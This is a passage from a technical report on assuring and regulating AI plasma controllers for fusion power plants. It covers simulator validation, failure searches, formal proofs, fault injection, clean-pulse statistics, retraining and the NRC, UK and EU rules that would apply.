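| Validate the simulator on unseen pulses | How far simulated plasmas depart from recorded ones | Its accuracy for plasmas nobody has yet made |
| Search for failures in simulation | Particular failures, and roughly where they begin | Failures caused by physics missing from the simulator |
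| Inject faults on the real control hardware | Timing, wiring and the response to broken equipment | How a real plasma responds |
| Run silently beside the existing controller | Behaviour on live data, and how often alarms occur | What the plasma would have done under AI control |
| Hold limited live trials | Control of a real plasma | Rare failures |

### Where the controller may act

A test result applies only to the conditions of the test, so the developer has to write down the operating domain before testing. In practice runs for one group of DIII-D shape controllers, Subbotin and colleagues varied the plasma's starting central temperature from about 12 to 58 million degrees. Each controller also works with only one arrangement of the panel that connects DIII-D's coils to their power supplies. Staff sometimes rewire that panel between pulses, so the domain has to include the state of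 the hardware.

These networks receive no temperature reading, so they cannot detect whether the plasma is within the range they were trained on. A separate monitor has to check this, and it can check only quantities that the plant measures during a pulse.

A controller does not always fail immediately when it leaves its domain. The DIII-D team trained one controller on a plasma with only short bursts of beam heating at 2 megawatts, then used it on a plasma with steady beam heating at 7.5 megawatts. The controller held the plasma's shape, but with larger errors that disappeared when the beams switched off. This is reassuring, but a single pulse is not enough to establish how a controller behaves outside its domain.

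Separate minimum and maximum values may also describe the domain badly. In their simulated startups on EAST, Adishchev and colleagues found that success depended mainly on the combination of target current and plasma size. The controller was likely to form the X-points if

*a* > 0.204 *I* − 37.8,

where *a* is half the plasma's width in centimetres and *I* is the current in kiloamperes. At 300 kiloamperes the plasma needs a half-width of about 23.5 centimetres, and at 350 about 34. A domain that listed current and size separately would either admit many failures or exclude many good plasmas. The formula also predicts only that the X-points form. A plant would need a stricter boundary for plasmas that the controller can hold to the end.

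### Checking the simulator against real pulses

To validate a simulator, engineers give it the commands recorded in a real pulse and compare the plasma it predicts with the measured one. They must use pulses that were not used to build or tune the simulator. They should hold back whole pulses, because slices of the same pulse are too similar to use some for tuning and others for testing. An assessor should also keep a separate, sealed set of pulses and use it only once, because a team that tries ten versions on the same test pulses and keeps the best has started tuning to those pulses.

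The comparison has to cover the quantities that matter for the task. For vertical control, the most important is how fast an uncorrected drift grows. *Praxist* (2026) reports that the simulator FreeGSNKE reproduces the growth rates measured in vertical-displacement experiments on MAST Upgrade. This is good evidence that the simulator is suitable for testing a vertical controller, but little evidence that it is accurate in the exhaust region, where an unforeseen interaction spoiled one of the MAST Upgrade pulses described earlier.

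A simulator may also contain learned components with their own limited ranges of valid inputs. *Duqtools* (2024) describes simulations that produced anomalous plasma shapes. It was unclear whether these were real physics or came from a neural network, trained on JET data, that had received unfamiliar inputs. A simulator used for safety evidence should record every time a learned component receives inputs outside its range.

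Implausible results are another warning. In three simulated startups that Adishchev and colleagues describe in detail, the safety factor at the plasma's centre settled at 0.5 to 0.6. The safety factor is the number of times a field line goes round the ring the long way for each turn the short way. In a real tokamak, repeated internal crashes usually keep the central value closer to 1, so the simulator may not include these crashes. The team assumed for this work that the simulator was already verified, but a plant developer could not make that assumption.

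### Looking for failures in simulation

Once the simulator is good enough, the developer should use it to try to make the controller fail. Adishchev and colleagues spread 1,024 runs evenly over 11 target quantities, including current, density and shape. With 11 quantities, a region that covers half the range of each one fills only 1/2,048 of the space of possible targets. If the controller failed everywhere in that region, 1,024 random runs would still have about a 60% chance of missing it.

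An optimiser can search more efficiently by finding the runs that came closest to a limit and trying variations on them. The search should also vary conditions other than the targets. Every EAST run began from the same plasma, whereas a plant's controller will have to handle different starting plasmas, weak power supplies and faulty sensors, sometimes together.

The EAST failures occurred mostly at high current and density, where the team believes the targets may be unattainable without external heating. That explanation is acceptable for a tool that designs pulses, but a plant controller given an impossible target must still keep the plasma safe. The developer should therefore count those runs as failures unless the controller ended them gently.

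### Formal proof, with a small example

A simulation tests one case at a time, whereas formal verification uses mathematics to cover every case in a stated range, provided that the equations describe the machine correctly. The following example is an attempt to prove that a neural network never lets the plasma drift more than 10 millimetres from its intended height. It uses the drift growth rate from the earlier illustrations, a factor of 1.22 every millisecond.

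If *z* is the height error in millimetres, *u* the correction and *w* a disturbance of up to 1 millimetre either way, the error one millisecond later is

*z*(next) = 1.22 *z* − *u* + *w*.

The network has two units, and its output is

*u* = 0.8 max(0, *z*) − 0.8 max(0, −*z*).

1. **Bound the network's output.** If *z* is between 5 and 10, the first unit gives 5 to 10 and the second gives 0. The correction is therefore between 4 and 8 millimetres. If *z* is between 0 and 5, the correction is between 0 and 4.
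2. **Calculate the reachable set**, here every height the plasma could have one millisecond later. Starting between 5 and 10, the highest value is 12.2 − 4 + 1 = 9.2 and the lowest is 6.1 − 8 − 1 = −2.9. Starting between 0 and 5, the result lies between −5 and 7.1. Negative heights give the mirror image.
3. **Check a barrier function**, a quantity that stays at or above zero while the plasma is safe. Here it is *h* = 10 − |*z*|. Step 2 shows that if *h* is not negative now, it cannot be negative a millisecond later. The same argument applies to every later millisecond, so the plasma never leaves the band.

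The proof works only because it splits the range at 5 millimetres. Treating 0 to 10 as one interval would pair the largest height with the smallest correction and give an upper limit of 13.2 millimetres, which is too high for the proof. Larger networks need many such splits, which is the main reason verification becomes slow.

The result also depends on the growth rate. If instability rose tenfold, as it did on TCV because of a small gap error, a drift would grow more than sevenfold every millisecond, and this network could not contain it.

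Rizqan, Hole and Gretton (2025), in *Evaluation and Verification of Physics-Informed Neural Models of the Grad-Shafranov Equation*, applied the verification tool Marabou to a neural network that calculates the plasma's magnetic field. They checked whether the network, which had 60 hidden units, could place the plasma's magnetic centre outside a small expected region as the plasma's vertical stretch changed. Marabou found no such case for stretches from 1 to 3, the range used in training, and these checks took about two minutes in total. It found errors between 4 and 4.5, outside that range. A separate search for the centre of one plasma took almost five hours as a single problem and about 45 minutes when the team split it up.

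That is a useful demonstration on a small problem. Only the position and the vertical stretch varied in the two-minute checks, the training data came from formulas, and the network did not control anything. The DIII-D shape controller has 132 inputs, 256 hidden units and 18 outputs. A tool might prove that small sensor errors around one plasma state cannot change the controller's commands much. Proving that the controller keeps a realistic simulated plasma safe for a whole pulse is much harder, and no such proof appears to have been published.

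Proofs are more practical for a simple fallback controller. *Burn and density control in uncertain tokamak models with prescribed error bounds* (Berger, 2026) studies a model of an ITER plasma with five changing quantities and two actuators, heating and fuelling. It proves that a conventional controller keeps the errors in stored energy and density within preset bands without using the model's equations. Berger suggests that such a controller could take over from a learned one as the plasma approaches the edge of a band.

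When the heating or fuelling reaches its limit, Berger's method shifts the target and measures the error from the new target. The proof of the guarantee assumes that these shifts stay within fixed bounds. A plasma could therefore stay inside its band while the band moved away from the intended density, so an assessor should also ask for a limit on how far the target can shift.

*From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) uses a statistical margin instead of a proof. Its method, which is called conformal, measures a model's errors on cases set aside for calibration and tightens the safety limit to allow for most of them. In a tokamak control task, the resulting controller kept the safety factor near the plasma's edge within its limit in every reported case. Such a margin is useful for ordinary errors, but a few hundred calibration cases cannot support a claim about failures expected once in many thousands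 of pulses.

### Injected faults, silent running and live trials

In a hardware test, engineers connect a simulated plasma to the real control computers, networks and power-supply electronics. They then introduce faults, such as a frozen sensor, a late message, a reversed signal or a coil supply that delivers half the requested voltage, and measure the time from each fault to the fallback controller's first effective command. If that time were 12 milliseconds instead of the 10 in the earlier illustration, the monitor would have to switch to the fallback at a drift of 3.6 millimetres rather than about 5.

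Tests should include some faults in combination. *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (Gupta, 2026) examined 300 pulses from MAST and found that the density interferometer and a light detector always lost the same share of their data. Both relied on one trigger, which sometimes fired late. A test that disabled one instrument at a time would never reproduce this failure.

The test must also use the exact software that will run in the plant. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* reports that the team converts many of its trained networks into another programming language before installing them. This conversion can introduce errors. The DIII-D software also lets engineers replace the edge-burst predictor's output with a chosen signal to check how other algorithms respond. This tests the connections between algorithms well, but it bypasses the predictor, which needs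 its own test.

During silent running, the AI receives live measurements and computes commands, but the existing controller operates the machine. This can reveal crashes, missed deadlines and frequent departures from the operating domain. It is a nearly complete test for a disruption predictor, provided that nobody acts on the alarms. It is a much weaker test for a controller because the plasma never responds to the AI's commands. If the AI computes a higher coil voltage than the existing controller applies, its command would soon have produced a different plasma from the one recorded.

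Only a live trial can test the controller in closed loop with a real plasma. Running trials at the end of pulses that serve other experiments, as on DIII-D, reduces the extra machine time needed. Before a trial, the developer should write down what counts as a failure and when the fallback must take over, then report the results of every pulse. The accuracy figures should include the moments just after each handover. The safety case should specify how much authority the AI has in each trial.

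### Unfamiliar plasmas, faulty sensors and ageing walls

No set of tests covers every condition, so the control system also needs to detect unfamiliar plasma conditions during operation. The simplest method checks whether each measurement is within its training range, but it misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. Another method compares several models trained in different ways and treats disagreement between their outputs as a warning. *Robust Confinement State Classification with Uncertainty Quantification through Ensembled Data-Driven Methods* (2025) uses this method with neural networks and decision trees that classify how well a plasma in the TCV tokamak is holding its heat. Models trained on the same pulses can still make the same mistake, in which case their outputs match and there is no warning.

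A model can perform well on inputs unlike its training data. *DKEKAN* (2026) describes a network, trained on plasma profiles from EAST, that calculates a force affecting the plasma's rotation. Its results stayed close to those of the original physics code on ITER-like profiles far outside the training data. A detector that stopped the plant for every unfamiliar plasma would therefore cause some needless stops. A developer could test the detector by removing one type of plasma from the training data, then recording how often the detector flags that type and whether the warning comes before control gets worse.

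Gupta's tests show that a single score can be misleading when sensors are faulty. He trained four models to predict MAST's plasma current 100 milliseconds ahead and tested them on 50 pulses. When he corrupted the most recent data, one neural network's prediction error more than tripled, and the network raised no successful alarms. The error of a simpler model based on summary statistics rose by only 37%. Replacing the network's missing values with averages restored its alarms in all 50 pulses. However, all 50 ended in disruptions, so an alarm that was always on would have scored just as well. The test has to include pulses without disruptions before anyone can recommend this remedy.

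Slow drift is harder to detect than missing data because each reading looks normal. Magnetic sensors measure changes in the field, which electronics add up over time, so a tiny constant error grows during a long pulse. As plasma erodes the wall and deposits material on it, the wall may absorb or release different amounts of gas, so the same valve command produces a different density. A detector that keeps updating its baseline may adjust to the drift and never report it. A plant should therefore repeat a fixed reference pulse, perhaps weekly, and compare the gas, heating and coil currents it needs with the original values.

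A disruption predictor at JET kept working well after a much larger change, the replacement of the carbon wall with a metal one. Vega and colleagues reported in 2013 that the predictor, trained only on pulses with the carbon wall, caught about 98% of disruptions in 991 pulses with the metal wall and raised false alarms in about 1% of pulses. The warning signs were apparently similar with both walls. A controller may not transfer as well, since it has to choose the right amount of gas or heating for the new wall as well as recognise trouble.

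### How many clean pulses are enough

The earlier rule for hours of failure-free running also works for pulses. If a controller completes *n* independent pulses without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its chance of failure per pulse is approximately

*p* = 3/*n*.

The example plant has 3,000 pulses and 30 demands on its protection each year. It can meet its target of 0.1 damaging events a year only if the protection fails on fewer than 1 demand in 300.

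| Claim, with 95% confidence | Clean trials needed | Time on the example plant |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 pulse in 100 goes astray | 300 pulses | Just over a month |
| Protection fails less than 1 time in 20 | 60 demands | 2 years |
| Protection fails less than 1 time in 300 | 900 demands | 30 years |
| The AI alone causes damage in fewer than 1 pulse in 30,000 | 90,000 pulses | 30 years |

One failure would raise the number of pulses needed to support the first claim to about 470, including the failed one. Repeating the same pulse on the same day adds less evidence than the formula assumes, because the pulses share the same wall, calibration and weather. A million simulated pulses without a failure would give a very low bound on the failure rate, but only for the simulated machine.

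A developer can therefore show within weeks that the AI rarely gets into trouble, but cannot wait 30 years to show that the plant survives when it does. The most practical solution is a protection system that engineers can test without a plasma. A trip that compares one measurement with one limit can receive 20 simulated signals a day, so 900 tests take 45 days. Engineers can check values just above and below the limit and know that they have covered the trip's important behaviour, which they cannot do for a network with 132 inputs.

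These tests cover the sensor electronics, the logic and the trigger. They do not show that a pellet injection will protect the wall, because that depends on the plasma. Some of the tests should also take place after months of service, because a valve that works 900 times in a row when new may stick as it ages.

### No earlier machine with the same plasma

The first power plant will have a plasma that no earlier machine has produced, so its developer will have no directly relevant training data and no unseen pulses for validating the simulator. ITER faces the same difficulty. In an account of an April 2026 workshop, ITER describes plans for a "world model", a simplified model of the machine's behaviour, trained on data from existing tokamaks. Staff would use it to rehearse pulses, then retrain it continually once ITER runs. ITER adds that its results must be "measured in reality, not inferred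 from software alone."

Training on other machines works best when engineers express the data in terms that apply to all of them. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) tests a network that predicts how fast a vertical drift grows. After training only on Alcator C-Mod, the network accounted for 78% of the variation among SPARC cases. Including SPARC cases in the training raised this to 94% and cut the average error by more than half. The test used only cases where the two machines' plasma conditions overlapped, and the SPARC values came from calculations because SPARC had not yet run. For plasmas outside that overlap, 78% may be optimistic. The disruption predictor moved from EAST to J-TEXT, described earlier, did much worse on real pulses.

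A predictor can also start without any disruption data from the new machine. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection Disruption Prediction Starting from First Discharge on Tokamak* (2024) discusses predictors that learn what ordinary pulses look like and flag departures from them. But a new machine has few ordinary pulses at first, so its staff have little basis for setting the alarm threshold.

Commissioning at low power provides real data at lower risk. It can verify the sensors, the coil responses, the vertical growth rates and every part of the shutdown. Berger reports that ITER has roughly 1,200 commissioning pulses in which to reach high control performance. Even if an AI controlled all of them without a failure, they would support only a claim that it fails in less than 1 in 400 pulses. That claim also assumes that conditions stay the same, but they will change constantly because the purpose of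 commissioning is to change them.

Tests at low power also leave out self-heating, which amplifies the effect of errors in the model. Suppose a plasma at *Q* = 10, which mostly heats itself, holds heat 10% less well than expected. That error is within the 15–20% uncertainty that Berger gives for the standard prediction. A rough estimate, using the same rule for how confinement weakens with heating, is that stored energy would fall by about 17% and fusion power by about a third. If all the heating came from outside, stored energy would fall by only 10%. A controller tuned at low power could therefore face a plasma that reacts almost twice as strongly to the same loss of confinement.

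Experimenters on JET and the Japanese tokamak JT-60U have made some of the external heating respond to the plasma as self-heating would. They could switch off this imitation at any time, so it is a sensible test of a controller before a plant burns tritium, although it does not reproduce the instabilities that fast helium nuclei can cause.

Cross-machine training and low-power commissioning work well together, but neither is enough alone. Before each increase in power, the developer should use the model to predict how the plasma will behave, with an error range. If the measurements fall outside that range, the plant should return to the previous power until the developer can explain why. Until the plant reaches full power, the fallback controller and the interlock system should have wide enough margins to work even if the AI's model is wrong.

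### What to repeat after retraining

Retraining changes a network throughout, so it can fix one failure and introduce another. The uneven scores of the disruption predictor that Koshizuka and Yaguchi trained three times on DIII-D data show how different two copies of the same design can be. A retrained controller should therefore repeat:

- the comparison of its training data with the stated operating domain
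- the whole failure search, including every case that any earlier version failed
- any formal proof that involves the network
- the hardware tests of timing, injected faults and handover to the fallback controller
- silent running, then limited live trials.

The developer does not need to validate the simulator again if neither the simulator nor the machine has changed. Tests of the interlock system also remain valid if the new controller cannot affect that system and does not place demands on it more often than assumed.

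Each new version of the controller starts with a count of zero clean pulses. If staff at the example plant replaced the controller every week, each version would complete about 58 pulses, which, if all were clean, would support a claim of less than 1 failure in 19 pulses. The record of earlier versions provides some reassurance, especially if the new version gives nearly the same commands on recorded pulses, but there is no accepted way to convert that similarity into a number of clean pulses.

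This makes continual retraining a poor fit for an AI that is controlling a plant. ITER's plan to use one day's data to improve the next day's predictions is reasonable for a model that helps people prepare pulses. Power plant staff could retrain their AI as often as they liked on a separate computer and install a new version perhaps twice a year. PACMAN lets users load new values for its Alfvén eigenmode model during an experiment, but a power plant's control computer should block any version that has not passed the tests. Staff should also keep the previous approved version ready to reinstall.

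## What regulators require

No regulator appears to have approved an AI controller for a fusion power plant or written a rule for one. A developer would have to comply with rules made for other purposes: radioactive-materials licensing in the United States, general safety and environmental law in Britain, and national nuclear or radiation law plus the AI Act in the European Union. These rules mainly protect people and the environment, so owners, lenders and insurers will have to set their own requirements for protecting the machine.

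### The American licence

On 26 February 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to license fusion plants under the rules for byproduct material, which are in Part 30 of the federal nuclear regulations. Byproduct material is a legal category that covers most radioactive substances other than uranium, thorium and plutonium. Hospitals, factories and laboratories in the United States already hold licences for it.

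In January 2023, NRC staff gave the commissioners three options: regulate fusion plants like reactors, regulate them under Part 30, or start under Part 30 and later write criteria for moving some designs to the reactor rules. The staff recommended the third, but the commissioners unanimously chose the second that April. Fusion developers had lobbied for that outcome, according to POWER's *NRC Proposes First Dedicated Regulatory Framework for Commercial Fusion Machines*. The law firm Foley Hoag's *Fusion Update* (2026) explains that using Part 30 spares fusion plants the construction and operating requirements specific to fission. The public comment period closed on 27 May 2026. The NRC must by law finish the rule by 31 December 2027, and no final rule appeared to be out by early November 2026.

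In most cases a state would decide whether to license a fusion plant. Thirty-nine Agreement States have taken over parts of the NRC's licensing work, and 38 of them would license fusion plants. Massachusetts, Virginia and Washington are Agreement States, so their radiation offices would judge SPARC, ARC and Helion's Orion. Under the proposal, states would have to adopt the main aims of the new application requirements, but not the new condition for granting a licence, which is that the applicant shows adequate training and planning to operate and decommission the machine safely. Two states could therefore ask quite different questions about the same AI controller.

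An application would have to contain:

- a general description of the machine
- a summary of the radiation safety aspects of the operating and emergency procedures, with diagrams of all interlocks, access controls, shielding and radiation monitors
- the organisation of radiation safety, including who has which authority
- the training that staff receive
- the plan for inspection and maintenance
- the method for keeping track of radioactive material.

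The NRC expects one application each year and estimates that the paperwork for it would take about 600 hours, or 15 weeks of full-time work for one person.

The plasma controller is not named in any of these items, but the summary of procedures must also describe any other systems "used to control radiation and radioactive material". A plasma controller affects how many neutrons the plasma produces, so it fits a literal reading of this phrase, though the phrase could be read more narrowly to mean equipment such as ventilation and tritium stores. The proposal does not specify which reading applies. The existing rules allow a regulator to request further information and attach conditions to a licence, so it could still ask for the controller's full test record, but it would not have to.

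### Where AI would fit in the draft guidance

The NRC's draft guidance shows what a reviewer would look for. Its sections on access control, power failures, operating procedures and emergency procedures do not mention AI or automatic plasma control, but a reviewer could raise either topic under each of them.

**Operators.** Besides the radiation safety officer, an applicant must name at least one authorised user, a person qualified to handle the radioactive material or supervise its use. The NRC's examples are people responsible for radiation protection, tritium handling or waste, and do not include the person supervising the plasma. The proposed rule sets no minimum control-room crew, and Part 30 does not require the individual licences that operators of fission plants need. A developer would therefore not need an exemption to run a fusion plant with one operator or none. This is the most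 important omission for unattended operation, because nobody would automatically have to justify removing the crew.

**Interlocks.** If someone enters the machine area by mistake, the NRC expects an interlock to reduce the radiation, sound or show an alarm, and stop the machine. It does not explain how to stop a tokamak at full current without a disruption. For example, a layout could have two doors 10 metres apart. A person walking at 1.5 metres a second would take nearly 7 seconds to get between them, long enough for a fast ramp-down on a machine like SPARC. Opening the first door would start that ramp-down, and opening the second would fire the pellets. Neither signal should pass through the AI.

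**Power failures.** The NRC points out that a fusion machine cannot operate during a power failure. It asks for backup power, where needed, for systems that radiation safety depends on, such as tritium ventilation and radiation monitors. The coil supplies also need stored energy to finish a ramp-down, but an applicant could leave that out if losing the plasma would not endanger anyone.

Applicants must describe realistic emergency scenarios. The NRC's list of events to consider begins with a disruption caused by loss of plasma control, and also includes electric arcs and coolant leaks into the vessel. A wrong AI command, a frozen sensor or a failed handover to the fallback controller would fit naturally among these scenarios.

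An applicant must promise to revise procedures only after management and the radiation safety officer have approved the change in writing and staff have trained on it. If the procedures name the approved version of the AI, every retrained model will need that approval. If they do not, the developer could argue that a new model is not a new procedure. A state could close this gap with a licence condition that names the software version. The recommended qualifications for the radiation safety officer are a relevant degree, at least 40 hours of radiation safety training and a year of similar experience. These include nothing about control software, so the state should also require a reviewer who understands the controller.

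The NRC encourages applicants to talk to its staff before applying. A developer with an AI controller should do so, because a late request for test evidence could delay the licence by however long the tests take.

### Britain

The Energy Act 2023 took fusion plants out of the nuclear site licensing that applies to fission. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates most British workplaces, is responsible for safety. The Environment Agency issues permits for radioactive material and waste in England, and separate agencies do so in Wales and Scotland. STEP, the prototype plant Britain plans to build in Nottinghamshire, will be an early test of this arrangement.

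British law sets a safety goal and lets the plant's owner decide how to meet it. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks to workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. If prosecuted, an employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. An owner who let an AI control the plasma without a fallback controller would find that hard to prove, because simpler protection is available.

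More specific duties come from the Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998, which apply to machinery of all kinds. Three of them match recommendations in earlier sections:

- A stop control must take priority over any control that starts the equipment or changes how it runs.
- A control system must not get in the way of the stop controls, and as far as is reasonably practicable a fault in it must not increase the risk.
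- Restarting equipment must take a deliberate action on a control, except within the normal cycle of an automatic device.

The exception would allow an AI to begin routine pulses one after another. It would probably not cover a restart after a trip.

HSE says it expects a risk assessment wherever AI affects health and safety, and suitable precautions, including cyber security. It does not normally approve control systems in advance. Some work with radiation needs its consent beforehand, and a plant that discharges significant amounts of tritium would probably need it, but this consent concerns radiation protection in general. An AI controller could therefore start work in Britain without any official having examined it. If an inspector later found a risk of serious injury, HSE could order the plant to stop immediately.

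### The European Union

EU countries license their own nuclear sites and don't all treat fusion alike. France licenses ITER as a nuclear installation, which requires a detailed safety case. Germany's government plans to regulate fusion under radiation protection law instead of the law for fission plants.

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, would apply on top of national law. Its strictest duties, short of outright bans, apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes safety components used in supplying electricity. It isn't clear whether a plasma controller is such a component. The Act's definition covers any component whose failure endangers people or property, which fits a controller that could cause a disruption. But the Act's introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it directly and aren't needed for it to function. A fusion plant needs its plasma controller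 to function, so the controller wouldn't be a safety component under that description. A disruption predictor that only fires the pellets would be high-risk on either reading.

A court can use the introductory text to interpret the definition but not to override it, so a developer should plan on the stricter reading and check whether the 2026 amendments changed the wording. The exemption for AI built solely for scientific research probably covers controllers on experimental machines but not those in plants that sell power.

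The developer of a high-risk AI system must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, and show that the system is accurate, robust and secure. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice abnormal behavior, disregard or override its output, and bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

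That last duty needs care on a tokamak, because a button that only switched off the AI would leave the plasma uncontrolled. One that hands over to the fallback controller and starts a ramp-down would meet the duty. Nobody could review coil commands every millisecond, but the Act requires only oversight that suits the risk, the system's autonomy and its setting. The plant's owner must assign the oversight to competent people with the authority to act. They could work from a remote control room, but an unwatched plant would be hard to reconcile with the Act.

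Developers of AI used in supplying electricity assess their own compliance, without an outside body. They must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, and retraining a controller could well count as one unless the developer had defined the change in the original assessment. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July moved the duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as electricity supply, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own safety laws.

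### Advice from nuclear regulators

The regulators with the most relevant knowledge have written mainly for fission. In September 2024 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, Britain's ONR and the NRC jointly published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They advise developers to consider first what would happen if the AI failed and how much autonomy it has. Developers should also use established safety engineering, take account of the people who work with the AI, and manage it throughout its life.

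The paper is not binding, and most of the officials who would apply it to a fusion plant do not work for the bodies that wrote it. ONR does not license fusion in Britain, and most applications in the United States will go to state regulators. Both countries should arrange for nuclear AI specialists to advise the fusion reviewers.

The International Atomic Energy Agency does not appear to have a safety standard for AI control of fusion plants. Its publications on AI include a 2022 survey of nuclear applications with a chapter on fusion, but that survey deals with research uses.

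### How strict should the rules be?

The NRC proposes light regulation because the fusion designs now under development contain no fissile material and their reactions stop on their own when something goes wrong. The agency expects credible accidents to expose people off the site to only low doses, for example below 1 rem. The hazards are therefore closer to those of other byproduct-material sites than to those of a nuclear power station. The agency adds that Agreement States have regulated laboratory-scale fusion safely for more than 25 years, and that rules that set dose limits without prescribing designs leave developers free to innovate. If a new design turns out to be much more hazardous, the staff must report back to the commissioners.

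For public safety this is a strong case, and it covers any AI failure that ends the plasma.

Nobody appears to have published the opposite case with a focus on AI control. The nearest text is the staff's hybrid option, which would have given the NRC a way to move more hazardous designs to stricter rules. The agency may also lack the capacity for the case-by-case review that light regulation relies on. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the NRC is losing staff unusually fast and that the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most experienced people. The hearing covered the NRC's wider work, but the same losses could affect its help to the states.

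An AI controller can fail by keeping the plasma burning when it should stop. The argument for light regulation overlooks this because it assumes that a failing controller loses the plasma. If a cooling pipe breaks outside the vessel, for example, a controller that is very good at holding the plasma makes the accident worse, because the plasma keeps heating the uncooled wall. Twenty-five years of small, staffed experiments provide little evidence about this risk in a plant of ARC's size.

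A regulator could deal with the objection without adopting reactor rules. American applicants with large amounts of unsealed radioactive material must already either show that a release would give nobody off the site more than 1 rem or prepare an emergency plan. The regulator could ask them to repeat the calculation assuming that the AI issues the most harmful commands the equipment can carry out. Suppose the dose is 0.2 rem if the independent shutdown works and 3 rem if it fails. The regulator should then examine the shutdown system closely and could spend much less time on the neural network. If the dose stayed below 1 rem even without the shutdown, light regulation of the AI would be justified as far as public safety is concerned. Workers would need a separate calculation because they are closer to the tritium and radiation.

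Existing American rules allow a regulator to request this calculation, and a British owner could include it in the risk assessment that HSE expects. The calculation would be more useful than a general demand for "safe AI" because it shows which equipment public safety depends on.

### What to submit, and what is missing

| Claim to be shown | Document asked for | Jurisdiction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
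| An accident gives nobody off the site more than 1 rem | Dose evaluation, or an emergency plan | United States | No stated duty to assume harmful AI commands |
| Nobody can be in the machine area while it runs | Description and diagrams of interlocks and alarms | United States | How to stop the plasma without a disruption |
| Staff can run the machine safely | Summary of procedures and description of training | United States | No minimum crew; no set tests for the AI |
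| Changes do not reduce safety | Written commitment to approve and train for each revision | United States | Retrained models covered only if the procedures name them |
| Risks are as low as reasonably practicable | Risk assessment | Britain | No agreed benchmark for an AI plasma controller |
| The control system cannot block a stop | No set document; test records would serve | Britain | No routine official check before operation |
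| Discharges and waste are acceptable | Environmental permit application | Britain | Does not examine plasma control |
| The site meets nuclear or radiation law | Safety report or licence application | Each EU country | Countries classify fusion differently |
| The AI is accurate, robust and secure | Technical documentation and declaration of conformity | European Union | Unclear whether a plasma controller is covered; developers assess themselves |
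| People can oversee and stop the AI | Instructions for use and description of oversight measures | European Union | No guidance on control faster than a person can react |
| The machine survives an AI error | None, unless people are at risk | All three | Left to owners, lenders and insurers |

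## Writing the safety case and handing over control in stages

An owner can argue that a fusion plant is safe under AI control by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. None of the documents that regulators request has to make that overall argument. A test report might record 300 pulses without a failure, for example, and the safety case would explain how that result supports a claim about the plant and what else must be true for the claim to hold. Because an owner will probably hand over tasks one at a time, each handover needs its own version of the case.

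### How SACE builds the argument

The University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) starts from the claim that the system is safe enough throughout its working life. It splits this into one claim about operation inside the operating domain and another about operation outside it. A tokamak needs both, because its AI controller may leave the domain while the plasma is at full current.

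Developers work through eight stages and return to earlier ones as they learn more:

1. Define the operating domain, the tasks the system may do by itself and the situations it will meet.
2. Identify hazardous scenarios.
3. Write a safe operating concept, the rules that stop those scenarios from causing harm.
4. Turn the rules into safety requirements for each part of the system.
5. Justify the design against those requirements.
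6. Look for new failures that the design introduces.
7. Show that the system stays safe outside its domain.
8. Verify the system by testing, formal proof or both.

A hazardous scenario in SACE combines a situation, a state of the environment and a decision. In the earlier example of the doubtful density reading, the AI is reducing power, the interferometer reads too low, and the AI adds gas. Engineers look for decisions that would be appropriate if the AI's measurements were correct but would harm the actual plasma.

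For operation outside the domain, developers have to test approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering. The system may recognise the boundary too late, or switch back and forth across it. For example, the illustrative plant's monitor hands control to the fallback controller at a Greenwald fraction of 0.90. If the AI resumed control at 0.89, the two controllers could alternate every few seconds, so a person should decide when the AI resumes control.

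SACE leaves the owner to define "sufficiently safe" before applying it, and to assure safety after the system enters service, when SACE's activities end.

### The UKAEA glovebox

In the nearest example from fusion, engineers at the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) and their partners applied SACE to a glovebox with two robot arms (Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues, 2024, *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics*). A glovebox is a sealed container in which people handle hazardous material through built-in gloves. The hardware was real, but the AI was hypothetical. It would recognise radioactive samples and take them through cutting, cleaning and packaging.

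In one scenario, the arm carries an object towards its own mounting frame and keeps going, which could breach the container. The team added a rule that the arm must keep a safe distance from the frame.

The team did not finish the safety case. By February 2024 it had completed two of the eight stages and estimated that the project was about 40% complete. Covering every task would have taken too long, so the team limited the work to four uses of the robot and left some tasks without a hazard analysis. No completed safety case appears to have followed. In January 2025 the University of York described a further project on reinforcement learning for a glovebox arm, meant to support a future safety case.

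Systems that keep a person in command have advanced further. AtkinsRéalis, an engineering company, reports that its remotely operated arm has worked in two gloveboxes at the Sellafield nuclear site. *RAICo tests digital twin robot system for nuclear work* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the collaboration behind the autonomous glovebox has since developed software that can alter an operator's commands before they reach a robot.

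Drawing on the unfinished case, Mulvana and colleagues expect an AI safety case to roughly double the time spent on safety assurance at first. They also conclude that developers cannot apply SACE once they have fixed the hardware. A tokamak developer should therefore start applying it before deciding how many magnetic sensors to put behind the blanket. The team also found that fixed automatic behaviour could, in many cases, easily replace the AI's decisions. A fusion developer should check whether this is true of each task before giving it to an AI.

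The team also found no guidance in SACE on checking whether a list of hazards is complete, so it relied on peer review. Two of the paper's authors helped write SACE, so this was not an independent trial of the method.

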